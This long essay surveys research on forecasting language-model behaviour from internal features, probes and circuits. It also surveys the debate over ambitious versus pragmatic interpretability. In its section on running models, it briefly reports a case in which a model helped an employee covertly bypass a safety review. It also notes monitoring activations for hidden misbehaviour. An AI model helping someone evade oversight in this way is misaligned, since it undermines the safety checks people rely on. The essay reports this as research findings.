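| Steering, chemistry questions | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Steering, physics questions | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Steering, law questions | 0.506 | 0.416 |

The first two rows are good evidence that features are sensible units. Ma and colleagues also described the same part of each activation using randomly rotated directions instead of the SAE's. The SAE's features had a lower median residual than the rotated directions in all 18 settings, for example 0.022 against 0.120 for verb agreement in Mistral-7B. In one setting, the two were nearly equal.

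The steering rows come from a harder test on Llama-3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that earlier researchers had selected for improving answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. They added different combinations of these features to the model's activations and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions. They fitted the formulas to 512 combinations and tested them on another 512. The formula with only single-feature effects ranked the combinations poorly. Adding pairwise effects helped overall but made the ranking worse for law. Accuracy in law was measured on only 100 questions, and the formula with pairs had 137 coefficients to fit, so it may have been fitting noise.

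The two kinds of test differ in several ways, and the study does not establish which difference caused the drop. The steering features sit at 16 different layers, so one feature's effect passes through the layers where others act. Steering also adds directions to an activation, whereas the main experiments only removed what was already there. The size of the change may matter too. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution in nine of the main settings, the residual fell in eight of them.

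Even in the main experiments, sums of single effects got the direction of the change from the original output wrong for 5 to 13 per cent of test subsets, depending on the setting. The sums also fitted worse at earlier layers, which have more of the network after them. In Mistral-7B, the residual for copying a name was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24. For comparing numbers in a smaller Gemma model, the residual rose with the number of features, from 0.046 with 6 to 0.087 with 20, and hundreds of features may be active at once.

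More importantly, these experiments do not forecast behaviour on a new prompt. For every prompt in the 18 settings, Ma and colleagues fitted the coefficients to 256 runs on that same prompt, and they tested the steering formulas on the same questions they had used for fitting. The coefficients may not apply to other prompts, since a single feature's effect can vary between prompts. Someone who can run a prompt 256 times with edits can also run it once without edits and read the output. Covering more features would take even more runs. A formula with single effects and pairs for 300 features has 45,151 coefficients and would need at least that many runs to fit by the same method. Testing new combinations on old prompts is reasonable for what Ma and colleagues wanted to do, which was to explain outputs and choose combinations for steering.

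### What the reconstruction leaves out

Adding up feature effects can at best account for what the dictionary contains. An SAE's output never matches the original activation exactly, and the difference is called reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so up to 35 per cent was unexplained. The unexplained part has no descriptions, so a forecaster can't tell from the catalogue whether it pushes a message towards billing or away from it. Ma and colleagues left this part in place in every run, so their residuals don't measure the damage from ignoring it.

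Reported scores can make the information a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses look much smaller than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports on an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, because some tokens' activations contain a few enormous values. The SAE reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but missed 33 per cent of the remaining variance. This barely changed the score, because the remaining variance was only about 0.1 per cent of the total.

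The same study describes a partial fix, which is to train SAEs to reconstruct activations with the dominant direction removed, then add that direction back. This cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9 per cent in the Qwen model but by less than 5 per cent in the other models tested. Many dictionaries from other groups avoid the misleading score because their makers rescaled or filtered the activations first. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two widely used collections, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the reported error.

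It is also unclear how low the reconstruction error has to be. A dictionary that misses 1 per cent of the variance could give worse forecasts than one that misses 10 per cent, if the 1 per cent determines the output in unusual cases and the 10 per cent rarely affects outputs. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of a small Gemma model. Prompts with larger additivity residuals had more errors about the direction of a change, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 for three behaviours. For reconstruction error, the correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01. A forecaster therefore still needs to test whether effects add up, even when the reconstruction score is good.

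### Different lists from the same network

Two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same network can learn largely different features even when only their random starting weights differ. If features were fixed parts of the network, the two lists should largely agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one SAE with its closest available counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features, while two with about 33,000 each on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones. Even after nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per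 cent of one SAE's features had no match in any of the others.

Feature descriptions do not reliably expose the problem. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its nearest counterpart in the second SAE was almost unrelated. Any one dictionary therefore probably lacks many features that a reader would find sensible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be taken for a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

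Newer work makes the instability look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The 75 per cent average is not directly comparable with the 30 per cent for Llama, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

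Removing the unstable features from the reconstruction harmed next-word prediction much less than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their firing less often. Many of the unstable features responded to surface details, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

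The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed. Suppose one SAE divides complaints about payment into refund requests and double charges, while another divides them into polite and angry ones. Both could reconstruct the same activations, but their lists of features would differ. A forecast that depends only on the region could still hold if the seed changed, even if none of the individual features reappeared.

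These measurements are averages over ordinary text. A feature that rarely fires contributes little to an average, even if it matters a lot when it fires, and forecasters are often asked about rare inputs. Stability across seeds is therefore a reason to believe a feature is not an accident of training, but instability is weaker evidence that the feature can be ignored.

The rule that stable features matter most also has an important exception. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the 50 features of a GPT-2 dictionary whose removal did the most damage were the least reproducible. On average, 47 of them had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause was again the dominant direction, which an SAE can rebuild from several features whose other components cancel out. The set differs between runs. Removing one of its features disrupts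 the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so that feature looks important.

Only about 1 per cent of features behave this way, so the result is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues. But a forecaster who ranked features by the damage from removing them and studied the top 50 would have chosen mostly features of this kind. Excluding features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking raised the share of the top 50 with a match to between 77.5 and 96 per cent. Training the SAE without that direction had a similar effect on the top of the ranking, but the share with a match across whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

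The type of SAE and its training text also affect how consistent its features are. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues, who argue that text from outside sources can be partly unfamiliar to the model being studied. Training the SAE on text the model generated gave more consistent features.

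The company could check its forecast by training a second SAE with a different seed and repeating the analysis. If it predicts from the first SAE that "My card was charged twice" will go to billing, and from the second that it will go to the technical team, the forecast depends on the arbitrary choice of seed. If the two predictions agree, the company can be more confident, though they could both be wrong in the same way.

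### The dispute over a complete account

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these difficulties. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the goal itself is mistaken. They argue that reducing a large model's terabytes of weights to an explanation a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph long, loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often lie. They also point to a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, including SAEs that did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. They propose studying patterns across many neurons at once, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

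The compression argument is strong against any short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one narrow decision, such as choosing between "billing" and "technical", if there is good evidence that the rest of the network doesn't interfere. It is also weaker against a catalogue of millions of features, which can keep far more of the detail. But only another AI system could read such a catalogue in full, and someone would then have to test that system's forecasts against the model's actual behaviour.

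In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists practical gains in response to the charge that the field has produced little, though without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. The discovery of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of a rival network design. Other findings improved steering and image models. These examples are evidence against the claim that interpretability has had no practical benefits, but they are improvements to models and don't show that anyone can use a list of features to forecast how a model will behave on edge cases.

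In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues for trying to fully understand how neural networks work. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with wrong assumptions. A debugger shows the program's internals and reveals many of those assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

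One test Gao proposes is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from the descriptions and see whether the model still performs as well. This would directly check whether a list of features adds up to a forecast. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels that explain simple behaviours, whereas a 2022 study needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is complicated because the newer circuits come from models trained specially to be easy to interpret.

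One commenter on Gao's post objected that humans can't fully understand a model because it absorbs too much of the world's detail. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect answer has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. A forecaster faces this difficulty when the features in a catalogue all point to billing but the catalogue leaves out a third of the activation. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue as part of a wider portfolio.

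In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind explain why their interpretability team stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. They had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores and found it hard to say what a better score allowed anyone to do. The reconstruction error showed "no signs of going away". Models can also compensate when a researcher removes a component, which makes removal experiments hard to interpret. The team now picks a concrete task that tracks a safety goal, tries the simplest methods first and judges every method by its results.

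In one of those results, a classifier built on a few SAE features generally did not perform better out of distribution than one trained on raw activations, although the team had predicted it would because people could interpret it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. That gives a forecaster a reason to use a feature list to find candidate rules, and to test those rules by other means.

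Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and want it to continue, but they think it should meet the same standard of practical results. A commenter on the pragmatic post replied that such standards can steer people away from major discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how long to wait for results. They agree that an interpretation should face tests it could fail. One task Nanda and colleagues suggest is predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour.

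Anthropic, which produced the 34-million-feature dictionary, has since moved towards the pragmatic approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. The team now gives more weight to monitoring activations for signs of misbehaviour and investigating why particular incidents happened.

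## When a model's internals have forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A forecaster may not need a full explanation of a network if one internal sign reliably accompanies the behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for such a sign in small transformers. The training data fitted two rules equally well, as the company's archive of customer messages did. They forecast which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its activations on familiar ones.

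### A bracket task with two solutions

Each network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The equal-count rule answers true when

$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones along the way:

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad \text{and} \quad o(j) \geq c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

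The two rules disagree about the string `())(()`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the equal-count rule gives true. By position 3, there are more closing than opening brackets, so the nesting rule gives false. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation.

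Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly using either rule. The unfamiliar test set had 1,000 strings like the one above, with equal counts but incorrect nesting. For all of these, the nesting rule gives false and the equal-count rule gives true. The share of false answers, called the nesting score below, shows which rule a network is closer to.

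Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers. Each layer had two or four attention heads, the parallel channels that make up its attention mechanism. The networks also differed in their starting weights, the order of their training examples and their weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

### Three clusters of networks

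The networks' answers on the unfamiliar strings formed three clusters. Networks in the equal-count cluster had nesting scores near zero, and 66 of the 270 scored exactly zero. Those in the nesting cluster had high scores, but only three networks answered false to every string.

The third cluster followed a rule that the task was not designed to test. These networks answered true if the string began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. Their nesting scores were about 55 per cent because about 55 per cent of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false cases there wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A forecaster who listed only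 the rules that fit the training data would have missed this rule.

Li and colleagues conclude that networks tend to follow one rule or another, with little in between. This describes the one-layer networks well but fits the three-layer ones less well, because their scores varied greatly and only 28 of all 270 networks scored 90 per cent or more.

### Attention patterns that revealed the rule

Each network gives its answer at a marker that ends the string. There, every attention head assigns each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that token. Li and colleagues checked whether a head's weights separated violations from other positions, with every violation weighted either above all the other positions or below them all. They called a head hierarchical if its weights did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds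 of position.

They predicted that networks with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head had a nesting score above one half. But 32 per cent of those that scored above one half had no such head, so checking for one would have missed them.

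Li and colleagues also tested predictions on networks they had not used for fitting. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Information used | New networks, known training settings | New networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
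| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row shows that if a forecaster has already tested other networks with the same settings, the settings alone give a better forecast than examining the internals. The internals helped when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, though only six of the nine combinations could be scored because the other three didn't produce both kinds of network.

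### The same test on English questions

In a second experiment, 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, turned statements into yes-or-no questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

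The sign was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76 per cent of those 59 mostly followed the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar sentences, 85 per cent had such a head.

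These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head were hierarchical, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting each model's behaviour from whether it had the head would therefore have been correct for about 57 of the 79 models. Predicting "hierarchical" for every model would have been correct for about 53, so the head is informative but improves only slightly on the best constant guess. Training settings could not have helped, because the models shared them and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

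### Removing the predictive heads

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket networks by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. The ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more. So although sign-matching heads were associated with the nesting rule, they worked against it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

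This reversal appears when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types. The two sortings differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones.

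In the question models, disabling the predictive heads changed hierarchical behaviour by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads predicted the rule but apparently neither supported nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, but don't claim it is common.

Ablation in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but often substantially changed the answers to unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who concludes that a component doesn't matter because removing it changes nothing on ordinary data could therefore be badly wrong about unusual inputs.

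### Prediction without causation

Whether the bracket heads explain anything depends on what an explanation is for. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) notes a widely held view that explanations are tools for forecasting, which it traces to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948. The heads do well by that standard. Li and colleagues take a similar position, known as instrumentalism, and compare their work to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance without establishing a mechanism.

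The usual objection is that the head may be good evidence of which rule a network follows without explaining how the network applies it, just as a falling barometer forecasts a storm without explaining it. Low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. Similarly, some event in training may have led the network to represent nesting, and both the heads and the rule may have followed from that.

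Hierarchical heads can help forecast whether a network will follow the nesting rule even if they don't cause it to. But if developers began selecting or training networks to have these heads, the heads could become common in networks that don't follow the rule. Without knowing what causes the behaviour, a forecaster also can't work out in advance when the correlation will fail, and has to find out by testing.

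In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that attention patterns fail all three. The verdict on prediction looks too harsh, because Li and colleagues' bracket results include forecasts from attention patterns that could have been wrong but were mostly right.

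### Causal features as predictors of correct answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answer was correct after a change in the prompt that should not matter, such as a different currency symbol. They expected the most reliable predictors to be the internal features the model uses to produce its answer.

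Their methods start from a simple algorithm for the task. To name the country a city is in, for example, a model has to retrieve the country and then output it. The researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activation from the first run into the second. They search for the directions that contain the causal feature, which are the ones that make the second run produce the first city's country when copied.

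*Counterfactual simulation* copies this part of the activation from a new prompt into runs on several old prompts that the model answered correctly. Suppose the model answers "Peru" when asked which country a new city is in. If the copied values also make it answer "Peru" on the old prompts, it probably retrieved the country in its usual way, and the answer is probably right. If its answers on the old prompts are mixed, the new answer is suspect.

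*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a simple classifier to identify the country from the causal feature, using prompts the model answered correctly. They then apply the classifier to the new prompt and use its confidence as the score. Confidence is low when the activation lies between two countries or far from all of them.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks with two changes per task. They compared the methods with the model's own confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe, a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for one change per task. Where a method had several versions, it shows the best-scoring one.

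| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a price is in a range | New currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Find the name that is not repeated | Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | Examples only from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
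| Answer exam questions (MMLU) | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten tests and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The lead in the last row is within the margin of error. When the Harry Potter passages became longer, the model's own confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.931 against 0.860). Value probing was much less consistent.

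Counterfactual simulation outperformed ordinary probes only when the prompts changed. On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe scored slightly higher on both tasks, with 0.955 on the price task and 0.940 on the Harry Potter task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) suggests why such probes deteriorate on new kinds of text. The activations still contain information about correctness, and a probe trained on that text can find it, but the relationship between activations and correctness has changed, so the old probe detects the wrong pattern.

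Unlike the bracket forecasts, these predictions require running the model on the new input, at least far enough to record the causal feature. Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer and a further run for each old prompt. The methods can therefore flag a doubtful answer when no answer key exists, but they can't forecast behaviour before the model processes the input. They also require knowing roughly how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which cover many subjects, Huang and colleagues could rely only on the shared multiple-choice format.

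An independent test on computer code gave mixed results. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge whether their own programs were correct, then predicted whether each judgement was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, both causal methods averaged 0.728 when the programming language changed, against 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for the model's confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the causal methods had no significant advantage. When the predictors for Qwen3-Coder moved from algorithm puzzles to practical programming tasks, every trained method scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

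Campos and colleagues also found that a feature can control a model's output without predicting whether that output is right. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the causal feature changed the judgement as intended more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet when the language changed, the same feature predicted whether the judgement was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. This can happen because a feature that stands for "yes, this program is correct" can control the answer whether or not the program is correct. Causing an output isn't necessary for forecasting behaviour either, as the question models show.

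### A failure forecast from a counting mechanism

Knowing how a mechanism works can also suggest an unfamiliar input that will break it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their position on the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains.

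In the main example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". A space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line, and it gives a line break a probability of 0.79. They traced the computation and found that some attention heads help to count the characters since the last line break, others compare that count with the usual line width, and later layers check whether the next word fits.

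They then examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. Git diffs list changes to program code and use "@@" as a delimiter. In these, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to "@@" instead, which can make sense because the count may need to start somewhere other than the line break. The researchers suspected that "@@" would also disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it is not a delimiter, so they inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the line's length. As predicted, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, and the model no longer favoured a line break.

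Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would have this effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few pairs that caused serious disruption mostly came from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that disrupted the counting heads more also tended to affect the prediction more.

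This is strong evidence that the mechanism is real, because it led to a specific and otherwise unlikely failure. But it is only one successful forecast, of the direction of a change and not its size. The researchers found the other disruptive pairs by running the model. They also chose a task that the model does consistently well, and they expect such tasks to have clearer mechanisms than most.

### From a promising sign to a tested forecast

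These studies suggest a procedure for the company that sorts customer messages. It could train 200 copies of its network with different random seeds and settings, then see which rule each copy follows by running it on messages where "is it about payment?" and "does it mention a sum of money?" have different answers. The company would then record the copies' activations on ordinary messages and look for a pattern that goes with one of the rules. Some copies have to follow each rule, because otherwise there is no difference in behaviour to match to a pattern.

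The company should set aside half of the copies before it starts looking for signs. If it tries 20 useless signs and accepts any that pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it can expect to accept one by chance. Testing that sign on the copies set aside will usually expose the mistake. The company should also hold back whole groups of copies trained with different settings, since scores in the bracket study fell on such groups.

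The sign must then predict behaviour more accurately than simpler forecasts do. *Pando* (2026) scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of unseen behaviour over methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The company's comparisons should include a forecast from training settings alone, which would have been hard to beat in the bracket experiments, and a constant guess, which would have been hard to beat in the question experiments.

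But the company has to run the copies on the unfamiliar messages to find the sign, and it could run its real network on those messages too. The sign is worth finding only if it also works for inputs or networks that nobody has tested.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from image networks' activations how well they would handle unfamiliar objects. In many small networks, they measured roughly how many directions the activations varied along for pictures of the same class. Networks with fewer such directions tended to do worse when their activations were used to classify new kinds of object, even if their accuracy on familiar classes was about the same. They compare such measures to cholesterol levels, which doctors used to predict heart disease before anyone understood the mechanism.

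Chou and colleagues applied the sign to larger public networks, each of which had an older version and a newer one that was more accurate on the original task. They predicted which version would do better on nine other image collections and were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the more accurate version was right only 37 per cent of the time across all the networks they examined. But their published results imply that always choosing the older version would have been right in about 85 of the 126 comparisons. The sign beat that rule because it correctly favoured the newer version of one network. It did not carry over to blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures of familiar objects, where ordinary accuracy was the best predictor, so it needs to be tested again before it is used for a new kind of change.

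*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) also reports success at ranking image networks. It scores each network by comparing the internal pathways the network uses for each class in different kinds of picture. Across 48 trained networks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of activation similarity.

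### Why one large model is harder

Computing a correlation across models requires many models. Li and colleagues trained their bracket networks in about 25 hours of computing on one high-end chip, but training hundreds of copies of a leading language model would be far too expensive, and smaller copies might use different mechanisms. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, and random variation between training runs to have less influence, which would leave fewer differences between models for an internal sign to predict.

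It is also hard to know which rules to look for. The bracket task had two known rules, yet a third appeared. For a large model that answers open-ended questions, a forecaster usually doesn't know which rules fit the training data or which inputs would tell them apart.

A forecaster with one model can use many labelled inputs in place of many models, as Huang and colleagues did. This works best for narrow tasks with checkable answers, and the labelled inputs must resemble the new ones in whatever way matters to the mechanism. The forecaster can also study one mechanism closely enough to guess where it will fail, as Gurnee and colleagues did. They needed no other models, but their task had to be simple enough to analyse, and they still had to run the model to check their guess.

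## The case for running the model, and how to probe it with altered inputs

Most of the successful forecasts from a model's internals also needed runs of the model, either to find the internal sign or to check the guess. A forecaster who can run the model might do better to skip the explanation and read the output. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A run gives the model's actual output.
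2. A run is cheap.
3. An explanation leaves out part of what the model does.
4. There may be no quicker way to find the output than to compute it.

### What a run gives and what it costs

A run can't misdescribe the model the way a feature description can, because its output is what the forecaster wants to know. But the model has to be run under the conditions being forecast. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and traces the behavior to a line in the model's standing instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A tester who left out that line would probably have seen nothing wrong. If a model chooses its words partly at random, one run also shows only one of its possible outputs.

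Running the model is usually cheap. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one language model looks for surprising behaviour in another and runs experiments to find the cause. An investigation typically involved 10 to 15 experiments with 30 responses each, and cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models. That figure excludes the cost of running the model under study, which the team hosted on its own servers. Runs become expensive when each one is a long job for an AI agent, and they can do harm if the agent can send emails or spend money.

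Explanations also leave things out, but an omission only matters if the missing part changes the output. An SAE's reconstruction misses part of the activations, and the descriptions lose more. Yet if the company's network really follows the rule "is it about payment?", that rule forecasts its decision on any message, even though it omits almost everything about the network.

### Computational irreducibility

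The idea that there may be no shortcut comes from the study of simple programs. We can use a formula to find a planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating its position on the days in between. But for some processes, the only way to find the state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. Stephen Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, calls this computational irreducibility and argues that trained networks rely on it.

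In one experiment, Wolfram used a grid of cells where each cell follows one of two simple rules. The goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switched the rule of one random cell and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This crude form of training easily found solutions, but most had no recognisable mechanism. A person can build a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the random search usually missed it. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to work, and that people can't expect a general account of how it works. Developers would then face a trade-off, because a system whose behaviour they can predict in advance can't make full use of computation.

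The experiment makes it plausible that training often produces solutions without a tidy mechanism. It doesn't prove that any particular network lacks a shortcut, since a process that looks complicated in a picture can still have one. Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold. The character-counting heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude look like such a pocket, because understanding them led to a correct forecast about an unusual input.

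Forecasters also rarely need all the details that irreducibility would make impossible to predict without running the network. A simple law predicts the pressure of a gas, even though nobody can track each molecule. Similarly, it might be easy to predict what share of messages a network sends to billing, even if the only way to find its exact reply to a message is to run it.

### Proving something about every input

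*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result about neural networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. The result concerns the problem of deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. For example, a safety engineer might ask whether an aircraft's collision-avoidance network ever reports "clear of conflict" when another plane is close and on a collision course.

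This problem is NP-complete. That puts it in a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a number of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches with a required position for each, and at least one of the three must be in that position. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be 1 for a switch in the required position and 0 otherwise. For each condition, the network computes

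$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This is 0 if all three switches are wrong and 1 if at least one is right. The network then adds up the results, so with 50 conditions, the total can reach 50 only if some setting of the switches solves the whole puzzle. A method that quickly answered such questions for every network would quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

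In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the same type of question for one kind of transformer. No algorithm can answer it in every case for the idealised version that theorists usually analyse. An algorithm does exist if the numbers have a fixed width, as they do in a real computer, but in some settings the problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class believed to be far harder than NP.

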